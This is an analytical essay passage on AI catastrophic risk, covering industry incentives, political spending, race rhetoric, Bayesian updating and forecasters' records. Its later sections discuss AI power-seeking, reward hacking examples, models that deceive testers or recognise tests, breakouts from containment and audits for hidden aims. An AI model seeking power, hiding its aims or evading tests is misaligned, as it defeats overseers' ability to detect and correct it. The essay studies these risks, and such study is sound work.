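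Some evidence supports Christiano's side. Researchers at Baidu published scaling laws for several kinds of neural network, including language models, in December 2017, just over two years before OpenAI's better-known paper. (Amodei had worked at Baidu until 2015, so the two discoveries may not be completely independent.) Google had also built its chatbot LaMDA without reinforcement learning, by training it on conversations that people had rated. But Google kept LaMDA private, so it is unclear how long it would have taken for someone bolder to release a chatbot and start the boom.

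To get better evidence, a developer could train one copy of a model with human feedback and another only on good examples, then see which one customers preferred and how much more they would pay for it. This would test whether human feedback matters commercially. Investors' records from 2019 to 2022 could also show whether scaling laws persuaded them to invest or they were already willing to. Neither would show exactly what would have happened without the worried researchers, but together they could show whether those researchers changed the timing of AI development by days or by years.

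### Whether talk of doom is good for business

A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so a warning about it can also advertise it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that spreads companies' boasts by accepting them. Bender and Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that AI hype hides exploitation and power grabs. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of existential risk draws attention and regulation away from people AI is already harming.

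These complaints could be right about the effect of doom talk without explaining where it came from. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky had no AI product to advertise when they gave their warnings. Companies might have adopted an existing argument because it suited them.

The more specific charge of regulatory capture is that big companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that only they can afford to follow. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech about his fear of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

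Safety rules can favour large companies over small ones. If safety tests cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could pay for them with about 0.03 percent of its revenue, but a start-up with $40 million in revenue would have to spend half of it. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, so the details of a rule are better evidence of regulatory capture than the speeches in favour of it.

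California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that exempted most start-ups. If the leading companies had wanted safety rules to keep out rivals, they should have supported the bill or asked for a stricter one. Instead, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after legislators had weakened it. That motive therefore doesn't fit the industry as a whole, although one company could still have it.

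OpenAI wanted to keep rivals out. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison quotes, Altman proposed releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers. One advantage, he wrote, was making it "harder for new efforts to get funded". But he proposed to do this by giving a product away, and he doesn't mention danger in the quoted passage. The email shows that he had the motive critics suspect, but not that he used warnings to pursue it.

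### What the political money is for

The opposite charge is that investors and companies pay to have the danger dismissed. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections. Most of it went to two networks that oppose each other. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced the money through federal election filings and the groups' own disclosures. (Super PACs are political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they operate independently of candidates.)

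| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Amount from them | $125 million | $40 million |
| Position on AI | Against rules that would constrain innovation | For safety rules |
| Given to its group for Democrats | $20 million | $15.4 million |
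| Given to its group for Republicans | $20 million | $7.9 million |

Money from the AI industry is funding both sides of the fight over regulation, though these donors have given about three times as much to the side against it. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the larger network aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Anthropic has said that its money may not be used on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. This condition achieves less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free the group's remaining money for campaigns.

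Koltai found that the advertisements bought with this spending often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The aim was apparently to elect friendly politicians by talking about whatever voters already cared about.

The money could still influence what politicians say. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. A legislator in another state might notice this and decide not to propose a similar law. That effect would be hard to detect because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to propose.

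The strategy also had limits. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Campaign-finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

The clearest case of money restricting what people say about AI is OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused even though he expected to give up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

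Nobody seems to have measured how large such effects are overall. Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the most relevant survey in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The worry therefore extends far beyond a few executives with a financial interest, but the survey didn't measure how money changes people's views. Measuring that would require following the same researchers as they joined and left companies, and comparing their public and anonymous statements.

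### Arguments and testimony

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof is about to collapse and points to a cracked beam. The homeowner can look at the beam, so it doesn't matter that the roofer wants the work. But if the roofer offers only professional judgement, the homeowner has good reason to ask someone who wouldn't profit from the work.

Claims about AI work the same way. Anyone can check the algebra in a model of two firms racing to build AI, regardless of who funded the model. But when Clark (2025) says in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that what happens inside AI systems is "inherently very scary", readers have to rely partly on his judgement and honesty. Anthropic could benefit from the statement whether or not he was frightened, so the statement alone is weak evidence. A reassuring statement from an investor in Leading the Future is weak evidence for the same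 reason.

People are more believable when they give something up to say what they think. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's money. These sacrifices are good evidence that they meant what they said, but much weaker evidence that they were right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

### "The future of AI is already written"

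Money can also influence what people say about whether anyone has a choice in building advanced AI. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that economic incentives drive its development, and conclude that people should build it faster. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies appear in a roughly fixed order.
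2. Different people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886.
3. Societies can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, or one that pays off slowly, such as human cloning. They can't permanently give up one that brings a quick and overwhelming advantage.
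4. AI that replaces workers will bring such an advantage, so somebody will build it.
5. It will also bring wealth and medical cures, so it is better to have it sooner.

The second step is true, but it isn't enough to support their conclusion. Héroult was working on the same problem, so the world could have managed without Hall. But no government tried to stop the two men, so the example doesn't show that governments couldn't have.

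Their example from AI is weaker. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They take this short gap as a sign that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. But OpenAI exists partly because Altman believed AI would happen anyway. The gap shows how quickly people with that belief could build GPT-4, but others might have taken longer.

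The fifth step also undermines the suggestion that people's choices hardly matter. Barnett and colleagues accept that people might delay a technology, and they want to avoid delay because earlier cures would save lives. If a few years matter that much for medicine, they could matter as much for safety research. Whether to hurry then depends on how dangerous AI is, which the essay doesn't discuss.

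In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing protective ones before dangerous ones. Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that humanity could become better coordinated than it is now. The essay they criticize ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Its writers therefore have a motive for saying that nobody can stop automation, but that doesn't determine whether their argument is right.

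### Talking a race into existence

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took nearly the opposite view of such talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of describing AI as one, and suggested that researchers look for other descriptions that encourage cooperation. Talk of a race can help start one. A government that believes it is in a race may speed up and cut back on safety, and a rival that sees this may do the same, which seems to confirm the first government's fear.

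Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used this kind of talk about China. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047 would let China take the lead. In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

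Transformer argues that China's government has mostly been pursuing goals other than AGI. The government's main AI strategy is about spreading practical uses of AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, compared with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI alone. But several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and their models are close behind the best American ones. American companies therefore face Chinese competition even if Beijing isn't racing for AGI. Transformer discloses a possible bias of its own, since its main funder is a foundation that is concerned about catastrophic risks and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

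There is a little evidence that talk of an AI race affects Chinese politics. America's 2025 AI plan opened by announcing a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark can't show how large the effect is, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that a group of British experts gave a similar warning in 2026.

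The atomic bomb shows how far such a belief can drive a project. The physicist Leo Szilard and others urged the United States to build one because they feared Germany would do so first. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the American project had enormous factories and its own momentum, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

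### Predictions that help to come true

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton on how often people make the same discovery independently. Merton also coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His main example was a healthy bank that people wrongly believe is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Anyone who spread the rumour turned out to be right without having understood the bank's finances.

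A forecast is good evidence of foresight only if it would probably have come true without the forecaster's help. Altman's 2015 prediction that nobody could stop AI is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because he then helped found one of the companies that built it. Predictions that people worried about AI would end up racing one another are also weaker evidence if those predictions persuaded such people to start companies.

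Other predictions lose much less credit because they could come true without anyone believing them. Good based his estimate of machine intelligence's value on what human intelligence was already worth, and Wiener expected factories to automate because it would save them money. The bidding for Hinton's team also showed that companies would pay heavily for AI without first reading about its dangers. So the early writers deserve most of the credit for foreseeing that AI would attract money, and less for foreseeing which companies would compete or how soon.

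Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Before the year 2000, engineers warned that computers would misread the new date, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that the engineers had exaggerated. If fear of AI leads developers to fix a dangerous fault in time, people may also decide that those who warned about it exaggerated.

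## Whether foreseeing the incentives is evidence of danger

Many of the people who expect AI to end in catastrophe also correctly predicted that it would be worth enormous amounts of money. Whether this is evidence that they are right about the catastrophe too depends on how likely AI would have been to become so valuable if they were wrong about the danger.

### What a boom should do to someone's beliefs

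Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely it was overall. For comparing two hypotheses, there is a simpler form:

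new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. When both hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change their odds.

Suppose that, years before the AI boom, someone imagined three possible futures and gave them these invented probabilities:

| Future | Before | Chance of a boom | After a boom | After no boom |
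|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fizzles | 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| AI is valuable and controllable | 40% | 0.9 | 72% | 8% |
| AI is valuable and catastrophic | 10% | 0.9 | 18% | 2% |

The overall chance of a boom was 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.5. After a boom, the chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 18 percent.

The boom has nearly doubled this person's estimate of catastrophe, so it is evidence of danger. But the whole increase comes from AI now being much less likely to fizzle. The future in which AI is kept under control has become more likely in the same proportion, and it is still four times as likely as the catastrophic one. The boom is therefore a good reason to worry for someone who was calm because they thought AI would never amount to much, but not for someone who trusted engineers to keep it under control.

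Without a boom, the estimate of catastrophe would have fallen to 2 percent instead of rising to 18. The two outcomes were equally likely, so the average later estimate is (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 percent, which is where this person started. Under Bayes' rule, the average later estimate always equals the starting one, so anyone who expects the evidence to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it.

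People can reasonably dispute the two 0.9s. In the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky once pictured, catastrophe could come before any boom. If the probability of a boom in the catastrophic future was only 0.6, a boom still raises the chance of catastrophe, to about 13 percent, but the controllable future becomes six times as likely as the catastrophic one, instead of four times. Someone else might think that the race for profit is what makes AI uncontrollable, so the probability of a boom in the catastrophic future should be 1. This strengthens the case for doom very little, because a boom was already so likely in the controllable future. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so the controllable future goes from 4 times as likely as the catastrophic one to 3.6 times.

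Companies' behavior during a boom can be better evidence. Suppose developers skip important safety tests in 60 percent of catastrophic futures and 30 percent of controllable ones. Seeing them skip the tests would double the odds of catastrophe from 1:4 to 1:2, which no amount of revenue could do in this example.

### Who should have become more worried

Someone who was always certain that AI would be valuable had already ruled out a future in which it fizzled. With the same odds of four to one against catastrophe, they would have put its probability at 20 percent both before and after the boom.

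Many people don't behave like this, as Carlsmith (2023) observed in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. A better model comes out, just as they expected, and they become much more worried anyway. His example was GPT-6, which did not exist yet. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Their estimate today should be

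0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If they say 18 percent, because the danger doesn't feel real yet, they are leaving out a reaction they could have predicted.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 65 percent chance that people would be able to build dangerously capable agents by 2070, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Together, those numbers meant he would be about 92 percent confident that humanity would be fine if such machines arrived. When he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He may have received new evidence in the meantime, but he suspects the first number was just wrong.

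Worry can still rise predictably without any mistake. Katja Grace gives the example of people in a boat who think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, they will pass a sign saying so after a mile. They think one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so they start with an 8 percent chance of death. Most likely they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10 percent. If they do see it, they will lower their estimate to zero. For somebody who expected valuable AI but wasn't sure of it, the boom is like the missing sign, and a small increase in worry is reasonable. If the passengers' estimate jumps to 50 percent, either they have learned something alarming about this waterfall or the 8 percent was wrong.

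By the same reasoning, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance that their risk estimate will ever multiply by x. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should be at least 99.99 percent sure of never seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2 percent. Similarly, someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom should give at most a 1 percent chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99 percent.

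Yudkowsky was already very pessimistic before ChatGPT came out. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" for his research institute on 1 April 2022. The announcement was ostensibly a joke, but he also wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. The boom could hardly have made him more pessimistic, so his confidence today has to rest on other arguments.

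### Carlsmith's six premises

The three-futures example treats catastrophe as a single possibility. Carlsmith's 2021 report divides it into six premises about APS systems, meaning AI systems that are capable, make plans and are strategically aware. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
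| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than attractive-looking systems that will | 40% |
| Some released systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. If the boom has fully proved the incentive premise, the 80 percent becomes 100 and the result rises to 6.4 percent. If it is also certain that people will be able to build such systems, the result rises to 9.9 percent. Going from 5 to 10 percent matters a great deal when the outcome is the end of humanity, but these two premises can't raise the estimate any further. The rest of the estimate depends on alignment and control. Raising the third premise from 40 to 80 percent would double the 9.9 percent to about 20,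 and lowering it to 10 percent would cut the 9.9 to 2.5.

The boom doesn't fully prove the incentive premise, either. Carlsmith expected other kinds of AI to play a large part in the economy in any case. His 20 percent of doubt was mainly about whether planning and strategic awareness would be useful enough. Chatbot subscriptions are therefore weak evidence for the premise, while sales of agents are much stronger.

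Incentives also affect the alignment premise. In an appendix, Carlsmith leaves incentives out and gives that premise 35 percent instead of 40, because people would be less tempted to release a flawed system without strong incentives. Taken literally, the two figures imply about a 15 percent chance when incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35. Carlsmith also found few reasons for comfort on alignment, and one was that researchers might have 50 years to make progress. If heavy spending brings APS systems by 2030, they will have had nine years, and the 40 percent should probably be higher. The size and speed of the boom could therefore make catastrophe more likely in a way that its mere existence does not.

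Carlsmith's estimate is too rough for the decimals to mean much. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1 percent to 40 percent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also acknowledged that a long chain of premises can produce a low number just because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. With a shorter chain, though, people can overlook how many things have to go wrong.

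In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith gave a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future. He had spent much of the year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, which made him more pessimistic. The plan relied on either good luck or help from AI systems that might not be trustworthy. That dependence is a reason to revise the premises about alignment and control, and it is unrelated to how much money AI makes.

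### How much power AI would seek

A sceptic can accept everything about the incentives and still reject the later premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading reasons for expecting AI to seize power are inadequate. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
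- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that found power useful might have similar reasons not to seize it.

He also thinks people are too quick to infer catastrophe from misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be willing to disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people, or care about something else so intensely that this outweighed its concern for them. The best-known laboratory examples of misalignment come from much simpler systems. One agent, rewarded when it could see few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned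 to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to do better. He asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the old fear that a machine would cause disaster by following instructions too literally. It is weak evidence about a machine that understands what people want but pursues something else, since such a machine could give the same answer.

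His objection to the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. In a toy version, an agent can settle permanently into any of four states, one of which is being switched off. Being switched off has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign four different rewards to the states, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal would probably resist it.

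Thorstad adds a place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If 12 of the 16 states are in Dreamland, the best one is there in three quarters of the shuffles. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that all the dream states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it implies that counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will prefer, and the argument about switching the agent off depended on counting them.

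This shows that an important step needs better evidence, though it doesn't prove that AI would not seek power. That step also affects the total more than the boom does. Someone who found Thorstad convincing and halved the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise would lower the total from 9.9 percent to 4.9, cancelling everything the boom had added.

### Trusting people who were right early

Most people can't judge theorems about power-seeking, so they may look at who has been right before. Matthews openly reasons this way. In 2015, as a journalist, he went to a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He expected to hear about malaria nets, but most conversations were about AI. He then wrote in Vox that he worried a speculative technology was distracting people who could be helping the world's poorest. He now says he was obviously wrong,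 and that he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI then "much, much more".

He was wrong partly because he relied on the silence of large institutions. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. These groups were worse at predicting the future than he thought, or less interested in trying.

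The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of the same name. Having failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, he writes, "the least I can do is update".

This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain forecaster has real insight into AI. Someone with insight would have foreseen the boom with probability 0.8, and someone without it with probability 0.2. After the boom, the chance that the forecaster has insight is

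0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

But the reader has to do the same calculation for optimists. Hanson expected machines to transform the economy and doubted that one project would take over the world. Ray Kurzweil also expected extraordinary progress and was much more hopeful about it. If an optimist and a pessimist both go from 30 to 63 percent, the reader has more reason to listen to both but still doesn't know which is right about control. Matthews draws a similarly modest conclusion. The community he now trusts disagrees a great deal internally, and he still doubts some of its boldest forecasts, such as economic growth of 30 percent a year, though he no longer dismisses them.

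People also remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and cites Malthus's population disaster as another failed prediction of doom. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong. If 100 people each make a bold prediction with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, about ten of them will seem to have unusual foresight. To judge any of the ten fairly, we need to know what else they predicted and how many others tried. A success also counts for less when the forecaster helped bring it about, as some people who worried about AI did.

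The most systematic study of such predictions, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. It found little sign that they were better than guesses. Among predicted dates no later than 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

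Even the grading of past forecasts is uncertain. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong and his co-authors rated Kurzweil's forecasts as surprisingly accurate, though far less accurate than Kurzweil himself had rated them. Luu's review of futurists was much harsher.

Being right about one question may also be a poor guide to whether someone will be right about another. Armstrong and his co-authors compare the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the subject. The scientists had built computers and programming languages, and their careful plan predicted that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Dreyfus predicted in 1965 that the field's optimism would fade. He was right, though the scientists had much stronger credentials.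 But he also claimed that computers couldn't deal with the ambiguity of human language, which they now do routinely, so his success in predicting the near future was a poor guide to AI's later progress.

Armstrong and his co-authors distinguish goals that need only grind, meaning hard work and resources that people can be confident will eventually succeed, from goals that need insight, meaning new ideas that nobody can schedule. Investment, chips and data centres are mostly grind, so a careful person could predict them from trends and incentives. Controlling a superintelligence may need insight, and a good record on questions about grind is weak evidence of skill on questions about insight. Even the people Matthews praises for predicting AI's abilities badly underestimated its revenue.

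Experts also do best when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks. Forecasters have had plenty of feedback on benchmarks and spending, but none on superintelligence.

To avoid being swayed by a forecaster's reputation, Armstrong and his co-authors suggest imagining that someone else had made the prediction, such as Warren Buffett, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the argument for misalignment seems weaker when the Archbishop makes it, the reader was relying on that reputation rather than the argument.

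### Predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards

Vinge wrote about competition thirty years before ChatGPT. The same thoughts published in 2026 would impress nobody. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for coming before the facts, since the facts support it equally well whenever it was written.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a good answer in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A person who already has all the data can build a theory complicated enough to fit every detail, including the accidental ones. Such a theory is overfitted and will do badly on new data. Someone who predicts data they haven't seen can't tailor the theory to them, so their success is a sign that the theory isn't overfitted. But if we can check the theory for overfitting directly, it no longer matters whether the theory or the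 data came first.

The incentive premise easily passes this check, no matter who states it or when. It is simple and follows from what people pay for human work. A detailed story in which every product launch since 2022 was a step towards extinction would be much more suspicious, because its author could have fitted it to whatever happened.

Early prediction therefore supports the theory that people would pay heavily for machine intelligence. It doesn't automatically support the same people's other beliefs, just as a correct forecast of the electricity boom wouldn't have shown that people would lose control of electricity.

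People who first hear the argument today face a different puzzle, which the philosopher Clark Glymour described in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the prediction of Newton's theory. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained the discrepancy, and physicists took this as powerful support for his theory. But the discrepancy was already certain, so P(E) was 1, and so was P(E | H). Bayes' rule then gives P(H | E) = P(H), as if Mercury's orbit provided no support. Likewise, anyone reading about AI risk in 2026 already knows about the boom.

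The usual solution is to imagine not knowing the fact and ask how likely it would have seemed. For AI, that means returning to something like the three futures and guessing how probable a boom looked in, say, 2010. This is difficult because, as Armstrong and his co-authors warn, people find it hard to believe that events could have gone differently, and even misremember their own predictions as correct. Somebody who now feels that the boom was always obvious will conclude that it is evidence of nothing, while exaggerating how surprising it was would give the early forecasters too much credit.

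### Whether anyone can test the claim of doom

If the boom can't tell us whether AI will be controllable or catastrophic, we need other evidence. Some critics say that no evidence would change the minds of people who expect doom. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers too little evidence for the claim in its title. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception. The paper replies that evolution could only select whole genomes, while developers can adjust every parameter in a model. It also points out that developers have so far had a chance to find problems in each generation of GPT models and fix them in the next.

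Yudkowsky and Soares answer that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. Nobody can predict how each molecule will move when an ice cube falls into hot tea, but the ice will certainly melt. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can be sure of losing to it. They therefore think it is unfair to demand a list of the events that will lead to catastrophe.

They are right that an argument can be good without such a list. But people are confident about ice because they have seen it melt countless times and have a well-tested theory of heat, and about chess programs because those programs have beaten everyone. Nobody has seen what a superintelligence does, so confidence about where AI will end up has to come from a theory of how training produces goals. Researchers have not tested any such theory nearly as well as the theory of heat.

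"Unfalsifiable" is also slightly the wrong word, because the book's title would be proven false if someone built a superintelligent AI and everyone lived. But if the title is true, nobody would survive that test to learn the result. That makes it important to know what the theory implies about weaker systems.

Developers have released many AI models and none has caused a catastrophe, which is some evidence about the risk. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been by now if AI were dangerous. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a similar problem in the war in Ukraine. Suppose there are even odds that Vladimir Putin is the kind of leader who has a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon each time the West sends Ukraine a new type of arms. If three new types arrive and nothing happens, the chance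 that he is that kind of leader falls only from 50 to 48.5 percent. It would take about 35 uneventful deliveries to bring it down to a third. If people expect AI to be dangerous only once it is much more capable than today's, uneventful releases should change their minds even less.

Worried people who count alarming behaviour as evidence of danger should become at least a little less worried when models behave well. Carlsmith remembers a worried person saying in 2018, roughly, that experiments could make them more concerned but only theoretical arguments could reassure them. That is inconsistent with Bayes' rule. If a model that deceives its testers raises the estimate of doom, a model that had every opportunity to deceive them and didn't must lower it, though perhaps by much less. Likewise, optimists who count every well-behaved chatbot as evidence of safety have to accept that a model breaking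 into another company's computers is evidence of danger.

### What would separate controllable from catastrophic AI

Carlsmith's 2021 report suggests looking for "warning shots", meaning cases in which fairly weak agents lie, break out of containment, or gain access to things without permission. He thought such cases should make people very worried, and that it would be best if they came early, while people could still control the systems and had time to learn from what had happened. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. It would be much more alarming if investigators found that the models had sought access for some purpose beyond their task.

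He also expected warning shots to become rarer as systems improved, whether or not the systems had become safer, because a more capable system can predict what its testers will notice. A year without warning shots is therefore hard to interpret. The best evidence would come from observations that a deceptive system couldn't easily fake.

| Observation | More likely if AI is | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
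| Agents gather money, access or copies of themselves that their task doesn't require | Catastrophic | A badly written task can encourage it |
| A fault that developers trained away returns in each more capable model | Catastrophic | Testers may be looking harder |
| Methods that make small models honest also work, unchanged, on much larger ones | Controllable | Someone must be able to check the larger model's answers |
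| Researchers can read a model's aims from its internal workings and predict what it will do in new situations | Controllable | The next model may work differently |
| Models misbehave less in ordinary tests | Controllable, but only slightly | They may recognise the tests |
| AI revenue triples again | Neither | None |

Researchers can measure how good some of this evidence is. In one experiment, they trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

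Suppose that auditors using the better methods find 90 percent of hidden aims and raise a false alarm on 5 percent of honest models. Consider only the controllable and catastrophic futures, with the controllable one four times as likely, and assume that the next powerful model has a hidden aim in the catastrophic future and is honest in the controllable one. If the auditors find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 20 percent to under 3 percent. But an aim that arose on its own in training may be harder to find than one that researchers planted. If the auditors would catch only 20 percent of those aims, finding nothing lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 17 percent.
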